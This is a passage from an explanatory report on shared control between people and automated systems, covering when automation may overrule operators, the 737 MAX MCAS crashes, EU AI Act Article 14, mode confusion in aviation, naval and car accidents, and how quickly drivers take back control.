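Although the detector is accurate, only 99 of the 1,098 alarms (about 9%) are correct. This is because safe commands far outnumber unsafe ones.

Now suppose that a missed hazard does 100 units of harm, that overruling the person always prevents this harm, and that the person would not have avoided it unaided. Overruling on every alarm prevents 99 × 100 = 9,900 units of harm. If a wrong intervention does 5 units of harm, the false alarms cause 999 × 5 = 4,995 units and overruling is worthwhile. If it does 20, they cause 19,980 and overruling is not worthwhile. The break-even point is about 9.9 units of harm per wrong intervention. The same evidence may therefore justify a gentle slowdown but not a swerve.

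Better evidence makes overruling the operator easier to justify. If two independent detectors must agree before the machine acts, they catch 98% of the hazards and raise a false alarm for 0.01% of safe commands. An alarm is then right about 91% of the time, and overruling is worthwhile even at a cost of 20.

That improvement disappears if the same cause can disable both detectors. As a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbed out of Bilbao in November 2014, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at almost the same reading. These sensors measure the angle at which air meets the wing, and too large an angle causes a stall. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't imminent. The aircraft lost about 4,000 ft before the captain stopped the descent. The crew then disabled the stall protection by switching off some of the computers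 that supplied the sensor data.

The person's own command is also evidence. Suppose an operator sees the alarm and insists on the original command. Bayes' rule gives

new odds of a hazard = old odds × P(insists | hazard) / P(insists | no hazard)

After one alarm from the single detector, the odds of a hazard are 99 to 999, or about 0.1. If operators insist in 90% of false alarms but only 30% of real ones, their insistence divides the odds by three. The probability of a hazard falls from 9% to 3.2%. The break-even loss from a wrong intervention falls to 3.3, so overruling is no longer worthwhile if that loss is 5.

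How far the controller should adjust its estimate when a person insists depends on what that person can know. Drivers who can't see an obstacle will insist as often when it is there as when it isn't, so their insistence should leave the estimate at 9%. A pilot who has lost their sense of direction in cloud may even insist more often when wrong, which would raise the estimate. An operator who has just inspected a laboratory with no humidity sensor knows something the controller doesn't, so the estimate should fall sharply. The controller therefore needs records of whether the person was right in earlier conflicts of the same kind.

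A second or third reversal by the same person adds some evidence, but less than the first, because one mistaken belief could explain them all. Repeated alarms from one sensor add little for the same reason.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a contrary command from the pilot reset an automated system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could then act again. MCAS followed fixed rules and had no learned component. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also move the stabiliser, which is called trimming, to keep the aircraft level without constantly pushing or pulling on the control column.

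The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original logic in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In manual flight with the flaps retracted, it worked like this:

1. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down.
2. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels.
3. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

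On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, then retracted them. In the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every movement, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

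The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The captain noticed the unwanted trimming and used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS trimmed the nose down twice, and the crew then used the cutout switches. The aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. According to Flightradar24,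 the second crash led to a 20-month worldwide grounding.

The pilots formally had final authority over MCAS because they could reverse or disconnect it. In practice, a reversal could last as little as five seconds, just as the chilled-water operator's override lasted only ten minutes. Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. Satcom Guru's *Connecting dots from command to action* (2019) explains that Boeing had designed MCAS to bypass a long-standing 737 feature that stopped nose-down trim when the pilot pulled back.

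Disconnecting MCAS also took away the pilots' electric trim. Earlier 737s had separate cutout switches for the pilots' electric trim and the autopilot's, but on the MAX the switches disconnected both. HeraldNet's *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on the differences between the aircraft mentioned only that the switches' labels had changed. With the electric trim disconnected, pilots could trim the aircraft only by turning a wheel by hand. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* notes that pilots of the much older 737-200 learned that the wheel might not turn if the aircraft was badly out of trim and they were pulling back on the column.

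Boeing had expected pilots to recognise unwanted trimming and respond at once. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the fault's other effects, such as conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews of the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight faced all of these together, and each responded differently. MCAS itself gave them little help. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had rejected an MCAS indicator light.

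Investigators disagree about how much the design was to blame. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash found that the design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control", according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The report also faulted the airline's maintenance and pilots, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) lists nine contributing factors. Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause of the second crash.

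The NTSB objected to the Ethiopian conclusion. In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, it argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB also found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and that Boeing had told all MAX operators about MCAS four months before the crash.

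The earlier Lion Air crew did keep control of their aircraft, so recovery was possible. But a pilot's authority is weak if using it depends on finding the right switch quickly amid several alarms. The FAA (2020) required Boeing to make the aircraft safe after a stabiliser failure even if the crew was slow to respond. Its review identifies the conditions that the original design failed to meet:

| Condition | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
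|---|---|---|
| More than one source of evidence | One sensor could trigger it | Compares both sensors |
| Respect for a contrary command | Could act again after each pilot correction | Acts once, until the angle of attack returns to low |
| A limit on the total effect | Each activation added a fixed movement | Stops while the column can still control the nose |
| Safety despite a slow response | Depended on prompt action by the crew | The changes above, plus a monitor that shuts down faulty trim commands |
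| A clear warning of the fault | Sensor-disagreement alert worked only with an optional display | Alert is standard |

Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that pilots can still override the redesigned system at any time.

Giving MCAS this much authority was also hard to justify because a wrong activation could do more harm than a missed one. The system was meant to improve handling at high angles of attack, but a wrong activation could crash the aircraft. In the worked example, when a wrong intervention does more harm than a missed hazard, the machine should overrule the person only if its alarm is right more than half the time. MCAS relied on one sensor and couldn't detect when that sensor had failed, so there was no sound basis for expecting it to be right that often.

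### What Article 14 requires

European law leans towards human authority but does not say that the person must always prevail. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

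Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The text leaves open whether a hard limit lasting two seconds would comply. A manufacturer could argue that the limit is proportionate if no driver could respond in that time, while a critic could answer that "any particular situation" includes those two seconds.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its original start date of 2 August 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities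 must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Act does not apply directly to many machines that share control with people. Cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, industrial machinery come under their own safety laws. The European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 and take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

An AI that only optimises a chiller's energy use would probably not count as high-risk either. Under the amended law, performance optimisation alone is not a safety function. The AI could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, for instance by letting a hospital's operating theatres overheat.

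### Limits that each position can accept

Someone who wants the person to have final authority can accept any limit that a determined user can override, such as a stiffer steering wheel or a request to confirm a risky command. They can also accept automatic braking when the driver has done nothing, if the driver can cancel it. A fixed limit, such as the 5 °C frost protection on the chiller, is acceptable if people chose it in advance and an authorised engineer can change it, because a human then still has final authority, even if the operator at the screen does not.

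Someone who would let the machine prevail can also accept limits that the person can't override in the moment, such as Airbus's limit on bank angle or a system that blocks dangerous lane changes. To justify such a limit, they need independent evidence that a hazard is developing too fast for the person to handle, and they must show that a wrong intervention would do little harm compared with the hazard. The intervention must also have a fixed maximum effect and end when the hazard does.

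Both sides can accept a plant's separate shutdown system, which overrules the AI as well as the operator. Neither side would let the AI refuse the operator's command for 6 °C on the grounds that 9 °C uses less electricity. The operator may have good reason to use more energy, and higher energy use is not a safety reason to block the command.

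## How operators lose track of the mode

Mode confusion means that the operator believes the system is in a different mode from the one it is in. The operator who entered 6 °C at 14:05 and went upstairs wrongly thought at 14:20 that the command was still in force. Most of the arrangements described so far also require the operator to keep track of a mode, such as whether a control block is in manual or cascade, or whether a steering motor has disengaged. Operators often discover their mistake through an automation surprise, when the machine does something unexpected or fails to do something they expected.

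### Two state machines

A state machine is a list of the modes a system can be in and the events that move it from one mode to another. The system's designer writes one down, and the operator forms a second one mentally from training, the manual and experience. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the two.

Take a simplified car that can hold its lane and its speed. Two functions that switch on and off separately give four modes:

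| Mode | Who steers | Who controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver | Driver |
| Full assistance | Car | Car |
| Speed only | Driver | Car |
| Pedal override | Car | Driver |

A button starts full assistance, and the brake pedal turns off both steering and speed control. If the driver turns the wheel firmly against the lane-keeping motor, the car stops steering but keeps controlling the speed. If the driver presses the accelerator, the car keeps steering and resumes controlling the speed when the driver releases the pedal.

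Suppose the driver believes the system has only two modes, on and off, and that any firm intervention switches it off. The driver has set the speed to 110 km/h and is following a lorry at 80 km/h when the exit comes up.

| Event | Car's mode | Driver's belief | What the driver notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | Full assistance | On | The car steers and follows the lorry |
| Turns the wheel towards the exit | Speed only | Off | The wheel moves freely, as expected |
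| Lorry stays on the motorway | Speed only | Off | The car speeds up on the exit ramp |
| Presses the brake | Manual | Off | The car slows down |

The mistake begins in the second row and has no visible effect until the third. While the lorry is still in front, a car in speed-only mode behaves much like one that a person is driving at 80 km/h. Once the lorry has gone, the car accelerates towards 110 km/h while the driver waits for it to coast. At an acceleration of 1 m/s², it reaches 91 km/h after three seconds. A coasting car that lost 0.5 m/s each second would have slowed to 75 km/h in the same time.

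A driver's mental model of the system can be simpler than the system itself and still be safe. Someone who always brakes before leaving the motorway can think of the system as just on or off for years without trouble. The simplification becomes dangerous when a driver treats two modes that call for different actions as one, as this driver did with manual and speed only. Engineers can search a design for such pairs by model checking, in which a program explores every reachable combination of states.

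### Surprised pilots

Much of the early evidence comes from airliners, whose autopilots gained many new modes in the 1980s. The psychologist Earl Wiener reported in 1989 that 55% of the Boeing 757 pilots he surveyed were still surprised by the automation after more than a year on the aircraft. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods found the same among pilots of a different Boeing at another airline. They then gave 20 airline pilots tasks in a simulator and traced most of the difficulties to poor awareness of the mode and gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked. A later survey of 167 pilots of the Airbus A320, a more automated aircraft, found more surprises.

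In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods explain why newer automation made the problem worse. The classic mode error is an action that would have been right in another mode, such as typing a command while a text editor is set to insert text. Because the operator has acted, they may see the result at once. An autopilot that changes mode by itself adds a second kind of error, in which the operator fails to act because they didn't notice the change.

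These studies show that experienced people lose track of modes. They don't show how often this causes accidents, because a survey collects the surprises pilots remember, and simulator scenarios include situations experimenters chose for their difficulty.

### How a mode change goes unnoticed

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, looked for the causes of mode errors in the design rather than in the pilot. In *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential* (1997), she and her colleagues list six design features that make these errors more likely: displays that are easy to misread, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes that nobody commanded, limits on the operator's authority, unintended side effects and poor feedback. An engineer can check a specification for all six before anyone builds the machine, and so find where people could make mistakes, but can't use the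 list to predict how many people will make them.

Mode changes that the operator did not command are common because many of them, such as mode shedding in a process plant, protect the process. In George and colleagues' driving experiment, a driver handed the steering back to the motor just by relaxing. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes the reverse case, in which an autopilot disconnects without the crew knowing. The disconnection leaves control to the crew, but the crew assumes the autopilot still has it, so neither is flying the aircraft.

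The same input can also have different effects in different modes. On an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. French investigators thought the crew had probably intended an angle of 3.3° but had entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, 3.3° is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

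The same input can also do different things in different machines. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) describes a driving simulator in which drivers could switch off the cruise control only with buttons on the wheel. While it was on, the brake pedal neither cancelled it nor slowed the car. The participants practised beforehand, but the car would not have responded to anyone who braked out of habit.

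Partial disengagement, as in the exit-ramp example, has a sensible purpose. A driver who corrects the steering hasn't asked the car to stop keeping its distance, and suddenly losing speed control in heavy traffic could be dangerous. But the driver has to remember that a single movement cancelled one function and left another running.

A clear display would help operators catch many of these errors, but designers often mark a mode change with a small symbol or abbreviation, which the operator sees only if they happen to look. A display may also name the current mode without showing what the machine will do in it. The driver on the ramp can't tell from the word "cruise" on the dashboard that the car is about to accelerate.

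### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the 1996 report by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the last 100 seconds went as follows:

1. At about 1,000 ft, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which tells the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. Engine thrust increased.
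2. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but the go-around mode stayed on.
3. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, the crew switched on both autopilots, which followed the active mode and tried to climb.
4. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the approach path. In this mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilots.
5. The column moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilots responded by turning the whole horizontal stabiliser to raise it, from 5.3° to 12.3°, close to its limit.
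6. The crew disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic stall protection called for full thrust, which pushed the nose up further.
7. The captain took over and tried to climb away. The nose rose past 50°, and the aircraft stalled and fell.

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain had said aloud that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the crew didn't know what the mode did to the stabiliser, or that pushing harder on the column would not switch the autopilots off. The Commission found that neither pilot sufficiently understood these functions, that Airbus's manual described them unclearly, and that the crew had no direct warning that the stabiliser was so far out of position. In 1993 Airbus had recommended a modification that would have let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing firmly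 on the column, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

The 737 MAX crews also fought a moving stabiliser, but a faulty sensor had triggered the movement. At Nagoya, the automation was working as designed and carrying out an instruction the crew had given by accident.

The first officer kept pushing against strong resistance for about half a minute. Tessier and Dehais argue that such a conflict with the automation absorbs the operator's attention, and that the operator persists with one solution and misses alarms and readings that would show it to be wrong. The operator's understanding of the situation then gets worse, which prolongs the conflict. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which French air accident investigators attributed more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to this narrowing of attention. The figure is uncertain because investigators can only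 infer a dead pilot's state of mind from the pilot's actions.

### USS John S. McCain

Mode confusion can happen without an autopilot. The US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was entering the busy Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017, with sailors steering from touch-screen consoles. Any of several stations could control the rudder, so the mode that mattered was which station had control.

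The NTSB's 2019 report describes how the crew lost track of the mode. The helmsman was handling both steering and speed. The commanding officer saw that he was struggling and ordered another sailor, at the next console, to take over the speed. While transferring the engine controls, the crew unintentionally transferred the steering as well.

The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to keep the ship straight. When control moved to the second console, the rudder went to the centre position set there, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but the sailor at the second console didn't know that control had moved there.

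The commanding officer then ordered the ship to slow down. The second sailor's controls for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and at first he slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept driving the ship forward and turned it further left, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Sailors at a backup station in the stern took over the steering, but too late. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten sailors died.

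The helmsman mistakenly thought that nobody could steer, and his colleague mistakenly thought that the helmsman could. The crew's emergency response added to the confusion, because each further transfer changed who had control while they were trying to work it out.

The consoles were in a backup manual mode, which let one station take over steering without the other's agreement. The NTSB named this as a contributing factor but put the main blame on the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from another ship with a different steering system, so they may have expected the modes to work as they did on their own ship.

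### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that also keeps its distance from vehicles ahead. The main court account is the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which sets out what Tesla and the victims' side agreed on and disputed before the trial.

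On that road, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode this limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at up to 62 mph with Autosteer still running. When such an override lasts six seconds, the dashboard shows an alert that the cruise control will not brake. The car displayed this alert 66 seconds before the crash.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound a warning or brake.

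In the terms of the simplified car, McGee was in pedal override:

| Function | Before he pressed the accelerator | While he was pressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Car | Car |
| Speed | Car, up to 45 mph | Driver, up to 62 mph |
| Braking by the cruise control | Available | Dashboard alert: will not brake |
| Automatic emergency braking | Available | Disputed |

The two sides could not agree on the car's mode, even with its logs. Both accepted that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, since it stays on when the pedal is pressed by up to 20% and McGee had not pressed it further, but they disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled automatic speed control and the emergency brake. The order is also inconsistent about the final moments. According to one footnote, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46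 m away at 62 mph. According to another, McGee received no alert after the first one.

In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was driving and "the car wasn't driving itself". It said his hands had been on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go. It also said the software that had detected the Tahoe was running in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not steer or brake.

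Pressing the accelerator has two possible meanings here, though Tesla's argument assumes it is a clear command. A driver may only want to go faster than 45 mph on an empty road, and may still expect the car to brake for an obstacle. In Tesla's design, pressing the accelerator also stopped the cruise control from braking.

McGee may have misunderstood this, but the evidence is less clear than the case's reputation suggests. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle when Autopilot was on. But he also said he knew that it would not stop at signs and that watching the road was his job. If he believed that Autopilot avoids all parked cars, he was wrong about what the system can do in any mode, which is different from mode confusion, the narrower belief that it was still ready to brake while his foot was on the pedal. He was also looking for his phone, so he may not have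 been thinking about modes at all.

McGee knew some of the transitions well. Autopilot locks a driver out for the rest of a drive after repeated warnings for inattention, and it had locked him out 23 times in three months. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims' side, blamed complacency and confusion about Autopilot's capabilities, but conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

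On 1 August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% to blame for the crash, and the company was ordered to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The plaintiffs had argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, that it monitored drivers poorly, that it should have warned or braked, and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The verdict therefore does not establish that mode confusion caused the crash.

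The judge refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Tesla, and so did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

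### Partial disengagement on the road

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has looked for patterns across many Tesla crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of them because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

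| Type of crash | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| Left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | 31% |
| Left the road after the driver's own input inadvertently switched off Autosteer | 111 | 24% |

The third group is most like the exit-ramp example. A driver nudges the wheel, perhaps while reaching for something, and unintentionally turns off the automatic steering. It's unclear from the summary whether the cruise control stayed on in these crashes. If it did, the car would have held its speed as it left the road.

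The 111 crashes show that inadvertent disengagement happens and can be serious. They don't give a rate, because the summary doesn't report how often drivers switched Autosteer off by accident and noticed in time. NHTSA also couldn't measure what each driver believed.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software, saying the remedy would make warnings more effective and "reduce mode confusion". NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 to check whether the remedy worked. By the time of the 2025 court order, NHTSA had told Tesla of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, 14 of which involved frontal collisions or inadvertent disengagement. Judging whether the remedy reduced the risk would also require knowing how far the recalled cars had driven.

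In a 2019 study by the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 80 volunteer drivers watched videos of a Mercedes-Benz dashboard and explained what the driving assistance was doing. Many could not say why lane centring was temporarily inactive. The volunteers had nothing else to do, so drivers in traffic might do worse, although owners of the car would have had more practice.

Many studies measure what drivers do with automation without testing what they think it is doing. Halin and colleagues had 29 drivers complete six simulated trips each and let them switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked. The drivers used it for a smaller share of the time in complex traffic, and a distracting arithmetic task had no significant effect on that share. The researchers argue that a fixed label such as "partial automation" matters less for a driver's safety than which functions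 are operating at that moment, since these change during a trip. But their experiment didn't test whether the drivers could name those functions.

### Nurses and a closed-loop ventilator

Hospitals have the same monitoring problem, though there is less evidence about it. A closed-loop ventilator measures a patient's blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, then adjusts the oxygen supply, the pressure that keeps the lungs open and the amount of air delivered each minute. Nurses used to make many of these adjustments themselves, but now they mainly supervise the ventilator.

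For *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (2021), Buehler, Herling and colleagues recorded where 28 intensive-care nurses in Zurich looked while caring for a patient on such a ventilator. Each nurse wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour of ordinary work. Sixteen had used the closed-loop mode for more than a year and 12 for less.

The nurses spent a median of 13% of the time looking at the ventilator. They looked longest at the conventional settings and often returned to the numerical readings, such as breathing rate and peak pressure. They paid little attention to the two panels that show what the closed-loop system is doing, although experienced nurses looked at the oxygen panel longer than newer nurses did.

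This could mean that nurses were using habits from manual ventilation to supervise the automation. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the panels may present information poorly, or that nurses may not fully trust the new mode. The less experienced nurses were more afraid of making mistakes with it; their median score was 3 out of 7, compared with 1 for the others.

The study can't show that any nurse was confused about the mode. A person can look at a display without understanding it, or know the mode without looking because it hasn't changed since the start of the shift. The area that the researchers labelled "settings" also included the choice of ventilation mode, so some of the longest looks may have been at the mode itself. The recordings all came from quiet early afternoons without emergencies, at one hospital and with one type of ventilator.

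A test of mode awareness would have to compare what the nurse believes with what the ventilator is doing. Researchers could stop a simulated shift without warning, cover the screen, and ask whether the nurse or the ventilator is controlling the oxygen and what would happen if the patient's oxygen level fell. They could also have the simulated ventilator leave closed-loop mode after a sensor failure and time how long the nurse takes to notice.

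## Handing control back to a person

A handover is the transfer of control from an automatic system to a person, or back. Switching to automation is easier to manage because people usually choose when to do it. The return to manual control often comes with little notice, when a situation arises that the automation can't handle.

### From alert to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads, and the lane markings run out ahead. The handover has five steps:

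1. **Detecting a limit:** the car's cameras lose the markings, or its map shows where they end.
2. **Alerting:** the car sounds a tone and vibrates the seat.
3. **Regaining awareness:** the driver looks up, finds the other vehicles and works out what is wrong.
4. **Acting:** the driver takes the wheel and steers or brakes.
5. **Stabilising:** the driver corrects the first movement and settles the car at a safe speed and position.

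*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews studies of drivers taking back control. Some found that drivers get their hands back on the wheel about as quickly in a difficult situation as in an easy one, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. A driver may therefore be holding the wheel before knowing where to steer.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This leaves out the last step. The time budget runs from the alert until the car reaches its limit, and Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

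time budget = takeover time + buffer

A driver who has 7 seconds to complete a manoeuvre and first steers after 3 seconds has 4 seconds left to finish it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why handing control back to a person is so difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave operators with those they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

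Automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert may lose that skill after years of monitoring. Operators also learn the current state of a process by controlling it, and someone who has only been watching has to work that state out under pressure. Their attention drifts when little happens. Yet a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives operators the least practice.

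Later evidence supports much of this, with some corrections. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

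Skill may also fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The AI also acted only as an adviser, and the doctors kept control of the instrument.

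In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth showed that people watching a clock hand for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that volunteers with two other tasks missed many failures of a consistently reliable monitoring system, but detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. An operator with several jobs may reasonably give less attention to equipment that rarely fails.

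The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 fits Bainbridge's account closely. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The crew had to take on an unfamiliar manual task while dealing with the same fault that had stopped the automation, though one accident can't show how common such failures are.

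### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45.

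To find out what changes the time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
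| Sound alert instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 s faster |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic and sound rest on five or fewer studies each. Age made no consistent difference.

A slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one, as the first row shows. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. A very fast takeover can be a sign of danger, since in some studies drivers under time pressure braked or steered too hard. The effect of a second takeover also suggests that drivers are quicker in experiments than they would be on the road. Most of the studies tested each participant more than once, whereas a car owner might go months before the first takeover request.

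Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published up to 2025. Their review includes 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, which may be why they seemed faster than simulator drivers.

The time budgets recommended in the reviewed experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. From ten of those experiments, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. If the recommended budgets are sound, a driver needs more than twice as long after first touching the controls as before. Seven seconds is a common budget in experiments, though some researchers who tested it judged it too short.

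### Why the mean misleads

A car travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, covers 90 m in 3 seconds and 300 m in 10 seconds. If a designer allows only enough time for the average driver to take back control, slower drivers will not have enough distance to do so.

The 1.45-second standard deviation doesn't show how many slow drivers there are, because it describes the spread between averages from different experiments. The spread between individual drivers appears within each experiment. In one that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A log-normal curve, a standard shape for such data, gives these estimates for the same mean and standard deviation:

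| | Takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.3 s | 130 m |
| Slowest 5% | More than 7.8 s | More than 234 m |
| Slowest 1% | More than 10.3 s | More than 308 m |

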